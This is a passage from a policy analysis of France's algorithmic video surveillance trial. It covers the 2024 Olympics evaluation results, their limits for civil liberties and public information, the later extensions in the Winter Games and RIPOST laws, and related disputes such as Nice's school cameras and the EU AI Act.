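The committee would have liked staff to leave bags or walk into forbidden zones on purpose to see whether the software reacted. The RATP considered rehearsing crowd movements with its own staff in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law allowed this.

Some of the good results are hard to interpret because users measured false alerts but not missed events. They often set high thresholds to spare their agents false alerts, which increased the risk of missing real events. A typical density setting required more than ten people packed at over five per square metre. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. The committee lists crowd movement among the events with broadly satisfactory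 results, but concludes a few pages later that the results are uncertain, which is the safer assessment.

### From alerts to interventions

Very few alerts led anyone to intervene on the ground:

- **SNCF:** seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object, from about 1,550 alerts.
- **RATP:** agents referred 62 cases to the security control room, a few of which led to an intervention. The RATP itself counts all 62 as operational interventions.
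- **Police prefecture:** one intervention, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. It also reports that 55 detections during the Paralympics led the command room to take some action, apparently a broader category.
- **Cannes:** one check on the spot, at the Christmas market, where the weapon turned out to be a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

The users' main explanation is that the Games were full of police, security staff and volunteers, who would have noticed most problems anyway. At one stadium, the committee saw a camera monitoring a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. At Vaires-sur-Marne, by contrast, the software covered a large uninhabited area with no permanent patrols, and officers on bicycles could get there quickly. The SNCF did not use the software in stations where it had plenty of staff, or in those where nobody could have arrived in time. This suggests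 that the software is useful in a fairly narrow range of places, where there are too few officers or staff to see everything but enough to respond.

The committee added that interventions are not the only measure of usefulness, because it also helps when an agent looks at an image and rules out a danger. It concluded that the software's operational value was "limited but real". Most agents at the SNCF and the RATP wanted to keep the software. A police agent whom the committee questioned during the Games was less impressed and said the software was perhaps the future, but "not the present".

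These figures are also relevant to the CNCDH's fear that agents would carry out the machine's instructions. During the Olympics, RATP agents referred only 14 of 2,085 alerts to the control room, so they were clearly not approving every alert. The software did not mark the part of the image that had triggered an alert, so agents had to find the reason themselves. The SNCF preferred this because it did not want the software to influence agents, while the RATP would have liked the marking. At Cannes, the greater danger was that officers would become discouraged and stop taking alerts seriously.

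### The findings on liberties

The committee observed no use of the software beyond the events, places and purposes that the law allowed. Users seem to have been cautious in doubtful cases. When fibre-optic cables were damaged three nights in a row during the Games, the prefecture considered using the software to find the cause, but decided that the law did not allow it. Officers watched ordinary footage instead and found that a beech marten had done the damage.

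The committee found no discriminatory use either, but it found that operators could exploit one of the software's errors to locate homeless people. In stations, the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. The committee could not establish whether the cameras deterred anyone from going to an event, which would have been difficult in such a short and unusual trial.

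Its findings on training are less reassuring. The prefecture gave its operators a two-hour module on the software and no specific training on civil liberties, which it considered part of every officer's basic education. RATP agents received about an hour on the software and a separate session on data protection. The SNCF added a two-hour ethics module on its own initiative.

The committee's reading of the EU's AI Act is also open to question. The committee thought the software was probably exempt from the act's extra duties for "high-risk" systems because it improves the result of a human activity already carried out. But the software analyses the images before the agent looks at them. The exception fits a tool that checks human work better than one that directs people's attention.

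### What the public knew

To inform the public, the organisations using the software put up posters with a QR code leading to a web page. The SNCF displayed 150 in its stations and the prefecture 40 in the street. The independent members of the committee found the posters too small and too discreet, and often missed them on their own visits even when looking for them. During the Olympics, 32 people visited the SNCF's page. Students from Sciences Po, working with the CNIL, interviewed 40 SNCF passengers and also concluded that the notices did not work. Most of the passengers had trouble telling the software from facial recognition.

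This weakened the safeguards that people had received in exchange for losing the right to object, because people do not request data they do not know exists. Over the whole experiment, the SNCF received eleven requests from people seeking to exercise their rights and could satisfy three. The RATP received three requests, all from people the software had not detected, and Cannes received none.

The committee also commissioned a survey from the polling company Verian, which questioned a representative sample of 1,005 people online in December 2024. AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone were favoured by 81%, but 76% also favoured cameras that recognise particular people, which the law forbids. The distinction on which the legal framework rests therefore hardly affected the answers. Although 61% had heard of the experiment, only one person in five claimed to know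 exactly what it was. Majorities also feared that AI would make general surveillance commonplace (62%), that someone would misuse it (59%) or that it would lead to discrimination (54%). When asked to choose a priority for public safety, 38% chose more officers in the street and 18% chose investment in AI video. The survey is weak evidence that people approved of this experiment in particular, although it is good evidence that most do not oppose such cameras in principle.

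### An order published too late

The most serious procedural failure was the late publication of the order authorising the software for the Olympics. According to La Quadrature du Net's complaint to the CNIL, the prefect of police signed the order on 25 July 2024, for the period from 26 July to 11 August. The prefecture published it only on 30 July, so for the first four days, including the opening ceremony, people could not read or challenge the order that allowed the police to analyse their images.

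Late publication weakens the urgent court challenge on which the Conseil constitutionnel had relied. Orders often covered only a few days, so a short delay can leave little time for a suspension to be useful. The prefecture blamed an internal error at a very busy time and said it had made sure this would not happen again. The evaluation committee found only this one case, but accepted that it had affected people's ability to go to court. The Défenseure des droits, the independent authority that defends citizens' rights, had alerted the committee to the delay and proposed that prefects publish their orders at least 48 hours before an event.

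## Extending the experiment after the Games, and uses outside it

The experiment's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it to 1 March 2027 in a law on public transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on procedural grounds on 24 April. Article 45 of the Constitution requires an amendment tabled at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the bill, and the judges found none, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a submission on a later law. Two of the experiment's four users, the SNCF and the RATP, were transport operators, but article 10 also covered streets, stadiums and concert halls. The Conseil did not rule on whether an extension would respect privacy, so the government could put the same measure in a more suitable bill.

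### The 2030 Winter Games law

The government proposed extending the experiment to 31 December 2027 in article 35 of its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Parliament adopted the final text in February 2026, with the measure renumbered as article 47, and it became law on 20 March. For almost a year before that, no service had a legal basis for using the software at events. The new law did not restart its use automatically, because each use still needs a prefect's order.

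Apart from the date, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026) shows modest changes to article 10. Agents' training must now cover civil liberties and ethics, which the police prefecture left out in 2024. An evaluation committee with an independent chair must report by 30 September 2027, and the CNIL's president appoints some of the experts who take part. Municipal video operators who are not police officers may see the alerts, but only to pass them on to the municipal police, and at least one municipal officer must supervise them at all times. This would have spread the work in Cannes, where one officer per shift faced about two alerts a minute.

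The 2027 end date was odd for an Olympic law, since the Winter Games take place in early 2030, more than two years later. The rapporteur partly explained it when she told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that time had run short before the Paris Games, citing algorithmic surveillance as an example. An early extension would let the services practise. The Assemblée nationale's report on the bill also acknowledged that the lessons of 2024 do not carry over fully to 2030. But practice that ends in 2027 is of little use unless Parliament extends the experiment again, which the government soon asked it to do.

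### The CNIL president before the law committee

Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, appeared before the same committee on 17 December 2025, while deputies were debating article 35 in the chamber. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025), she told the committee that the technology was not harmless even without facial recognition, because surveillance becomes permanent and no longer depends on how many people are watching the screens. This restated, in more concrete terms, the CNIL's 2022 argument that the technology changes the "nature" of filming. She did not ask the committee to accept or reject the extension.

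Denis wanted deputies to judge the software function by function rather than as a whole. She thought measuring crowd density, which helps the authorities make a collective decision, raised fewer problems than identifying individuals. Reliability also varied by function. She warned against "technological solutionism", since a camera does not resolve the problem it detects, but added that the heavy police presence at the Games may have made the software look less useful than it would be elsewhere. She praised the evaluation as rigorous and said such independent assessments were rare.

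She also gave the results of the CNIL's inspections, which the evaluation committee had not reported. The CNIL received about twenty complaints and carried out about ten inspections during the Games, then made further checks afterwards. The inspections covered algorithmic surveillance and the QR codes people needed to enter Olympic zones. The CNIL found no breaches. The interior ministry and the transport operators had kept to the permitted uses and deleted the data.

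Denis's answers about routine supervision were less reassuring. Élisa Martin, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked whether the CNIL had received the quarterly reports on the experiment. Denis believed it had received some, could not say how many, and promised a written reply. These reports are one of the few ways the CNIL can follow deployments without sending inspectors, so its president should have known whether they were arriving.

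Beyond article 35, Denis expected a forthcoming bill on everyday security to raise the question of general use of the software in towns' control rooms. She said the CNIL would examine whether this was necessary and proportionate.

### The RIPOST law

The Conseil d'État received that bill on 12 February 2026, a week after the Senate's final vote on the Winter Games law, and gave its opinion on 19 March, the day before that law was promulgated. The bill became known as "RIPOST", from the initials of its French title.

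According to an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, senators changed Article 19, on algorithmic surveillance, to extend the experiment to public roads so that the software could detect "rodeos", a form of dangerous stunt driving. In June, the Assemblée's law committee deleted the whole article by adopting *Amendement n° CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). The government restored it in July, without the senators' addition, through *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). Socialist deputies tried to keep 2027 as the experiment's end date through *Sous-amendement n° 1091* (Assemblée nationale), but failed.

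Parliament passed the law on 21 July (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026), and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld almost all of it in decision 2026-915 DC (La Quadrature du Net, *Loi RIPOST adoptée*, 2026). The measure on algorithmic surveillance is now article 50. The table compares the text adopted in July with the two earlier laws.

| | 2023 law | March 2026 law | RIPOST text |
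|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events covered | Sporting, recreational or cultural | Unchanged | Any event at particular risk |
| Places covered without an event | None | None | Places on a list set by the interior minister |
| Longest authorisation | One month, renewable | Unchanged | One month for events, longer for listed places |
| Evaluation due | 31 December 2024 | 30 September 2027 | 30 September 2030 |

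The purpose is still to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. But the events no longer have to be sporting, recreational or cultural, and the government gave an international summit as an example of the events it wanted to add. An amendment at the Assemblée nationale would have excluded political and trade union demonstrations. The adopted text does not exclude them, so a prefect could authorise the software at a large demonstration he considered particularly exposed to those risks.

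In a larger change, the software can now be used without an event. The interior minister can list buildings and places open to the public that are particularly at risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The government mentioned tourist sites. La Quadrature du Net objects that the list could include places in any French town, and that the authorities have interpreted the risks broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches. It also warns that three-month authorisations, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could become almost permanent.

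The Sénat's copy of the adopted text allows longer authorisations than La Quadrature du Net suggests. The three-month limit applies only to places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. Where the risk is permanent, the prefect can authorise the software for as long as the cameras are authorised. In 2023, the Conseil constitutionnel had relied on the prefect to justify each use, but at these sites he may now have to do so only once in several years. Long authorisations do give opponents time to challenge them in court, even if the prefect publishes them late.

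Under the text, an authorisation also "must" be suspended once its conditions no longer hold, which brings the wording closer to the Conseil constitutionnel's 2023 reservation. Article 10 used to name the services that could act on alerts, but it now refers only to "the competent security services". The rewritten paragraph also omits the clause on supervised municipal operators, which Parliament had added four months earlier.

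RIPOST allows less than the general use in control rooms that Denis had mentioned, since having a control room does not entitle a town to run the software on all its cameras. How close it comes to general use will depend on the minister's list. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net was still waiting for that list and asking which companies would supply the software, so the enlarged experiment had apparently not been set up yet.

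### More evidence or gradual normalisation

Supporters and opponents of the extensions drew on much the same evaluations. The Vigouroux committee and the deputies Martineau and Peu had assessed the experiment, and the senators Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie had reviewed the whole 2023 law. The government said it had widened the trial on the senators' recommendation, and argued that it would learn more from more varied and frequent use. Julien Rancoule, a deputy for the far-right Rassemblement national, told Denis that uneven performance and false alerts did not call the technology itself into question. He thought they showed a need for technical improvement, clear rules and systematic human checks.

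Vicot and colleagues concluded, on the contrary, that the evaluations had shown the experiment was ineffective and that Parliament should end it. This is too strong for intrusion detection, which worked fairly well, but about right for the detection of abandoned objects and fires. The 2024 results also came mostly from places full of police, so there was a reasonable case for a second trial in more ordinary conditions.

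That case does not justify everything Parliament adopted. The biggest gap in the evidence was how many events the software missed, and using it in more places for longer will not reveal that number without the staged tests the evaluation committee wanted. The March 2026 law leaves the content of the next evaluation to a decree, which could require such tests. The government could also use a decree to drop the functions that failed, since the list of eight events is not in the law.

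The timing of the next evaluation is harder to defend. RIPOST widened the experiment on the strength of the 2024 results and, in the same article, postponed the next evaluation from 2027 to 2030. The later report can cover the Winter Games and the permanent sites, which is a benefit. But Parliament could also have kept the 2027 report and used it to decide whether permanent sites were a good idea. Instead, it will receive the report three months before the experiment ends, when some sites may have had the software for years.

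La Quadrature du Net calls this a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension is too limited to provoke a real public debate. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026) raises a similar concern about security legislation in general, warning that governments introduce exceptional measures for compelling reasons, such as terrorism, and later make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. It asked the government to review these measures together, because their combined effect on liberties also matters for their constitutionality. In October 2025, the national human rights commission also feared that gradually extending private security guards' powers would get the public used to seeing guards do police work, in a passage that the LDH (2026) quotes in its note on the Winter Games bill.

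Article 10 has always had an end date, and the first one took effect, but this was because Parliament had put the extension in the wrong bill. Parliament has voted for every extension that reached a final text. If decisions about the experiment were based on the evaluations, the weaker functions would probably have been dropped and the scope would have grown only after better results. Neither has happened so far, so the critics' account fits the events of 2025 and 2026 better than the government's.

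Article 10 requires the State to test and certify the software before any service uses it. This weakens another objection that opponents raised in the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), that public authorities have no real control over the algorithms because private companies write them. The same speakers argued more convincingly that some towns had acquired such software without any legal basis.

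### Parked cars outside schools in Nice

The clearest example of such a dispute comes from Nice, which said it wanted to protect its schools. The town planned to use software on the street cameras outside them during opening hours to detect illegally parked vehicles in real time and alert the municipal police. The software detected vehicles rather than people, and would have been among the less intrusive uses of augmented cameras.

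The CNIL inspected Nice's municipal premises on 5 April 2023. On 13 November 2024, the CNIL's president gave the town formal notice to hand over an impact assessment for two kinds of detection, "line crossing" and "intrusion zone", and to ask the CNIL for an opinion on them. In its opinion of 15 May 2025, the CNIL concluded that current legislation did not permit the system at school entrances. Nice asked the courts to annul that part of the opinion.

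The Conseil d'État rejected the town's case in *Commune de Nice* (30 January 2026). Nice had relied on the provision of the Internal Security Code that lets public authorities film the street for purposes such as protecting public buildings and recording traffic offences. The court held that this provision authorises cameras but does not mention algorithms, so it does not permit the systematic, automated analysis of images from public places. It found that no other provision does either.

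The CNIL had published essentially this reading of the code in 2022. France's highest administrative court has now accepted it for live analysis of street camera footage, even in a case about parked cars, so other towns can no longer treat it as only the regulator's opinion.

RIPOST might reopen part of the question. If the interior minister decided that certain schools were places open to the public and particularly exposed to attack, a prefect could authorise software there to detect vehicles in a forbidden zone, which is one of the eight events. The software would have to be used to prevent terrorism or serious harm, so the town still could not use it only to catch parents who double-park.

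### Recorded footage, shops and roads

The CNIL's inspections of BriefCam, the program used on recorded footage, raised a different legal problem. Denis asked deputies to distinguish viewing images afterwards, particularly in criminal investigations, from analysing them live with software. An investigator searching an evening's footage for a red van already has an offence to investigate, whereas live software analyses everyone in view before anything has happened.

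The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because one product may offer several functions that fall under different rules, as BriefCam's facial recognition update showed. In December 2024, the CNIL issued formal notices, without fines, ordering the ministry and the municipalities concerned to comply with the law.

Article 10 does not cover shops, but their software raises the same question of whether the law should follow existing practice. La Quadrature du Net reports that many supermarkets use programs that analyse customers' movements to detect theft, including one sold by Veesion, although the CNIL and the Conseil d'État have found such software unlawful. The Assemblée nationale has passed a separate bill at first reading to allow a trial in shops, solely to prevent theft, until 31 December 2027. The deputy Paul Midy tried to add the measure to RIPOST, but the joint committee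 of both chambers removed it. His proposal would depart considerably from the 2023 law, which does not apply where only property is at risk.

Parliament was more willing to allow experiments on the roads. The RIPOST text lets intelligence units of the police and gendarmerie analyse number-plate data for movements that may reveal organised crime or vehicle theft, in a three-year trial. A separate five-year trial covers cameras on road maintenance vehicles, where software may analyse the path and speed of traffic to warn staff and drivers of danger. This second use is narrow, since the software analyses only vehicles and the text forbids facial recognition. The government must consult the CNIL on the decree for each trial, but it will keep the number-plate decree secret and publish only whether the CNIL's opinion on it was favourable.

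### The AI Act

Nice also argued that its software was not a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act, the category with the heaviest duties for systems the act permits. The Conseil d'État did not decide the point, holding that national law had to authorise the processing even if Nice was right. The ruling therefore neither supports nor contradicts the evaluation committee's view that the Olympic software is probably not subject to the high-risk duties.

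The act's restrictions on real-time remote biometric identification should not affect software that follows article 10, because it does not identify anyone. Adding facial recognition to the same cameras would trigger them. Denis told deputies that the CNIL would enforce the act's prohibitions and supervise high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics if Parliament gave it that role. The CNIL may then have to decide how to classify algorithmic surveillance. A favourable classification would free towns from some European obligations, but they would still need a French law before switching the software on.
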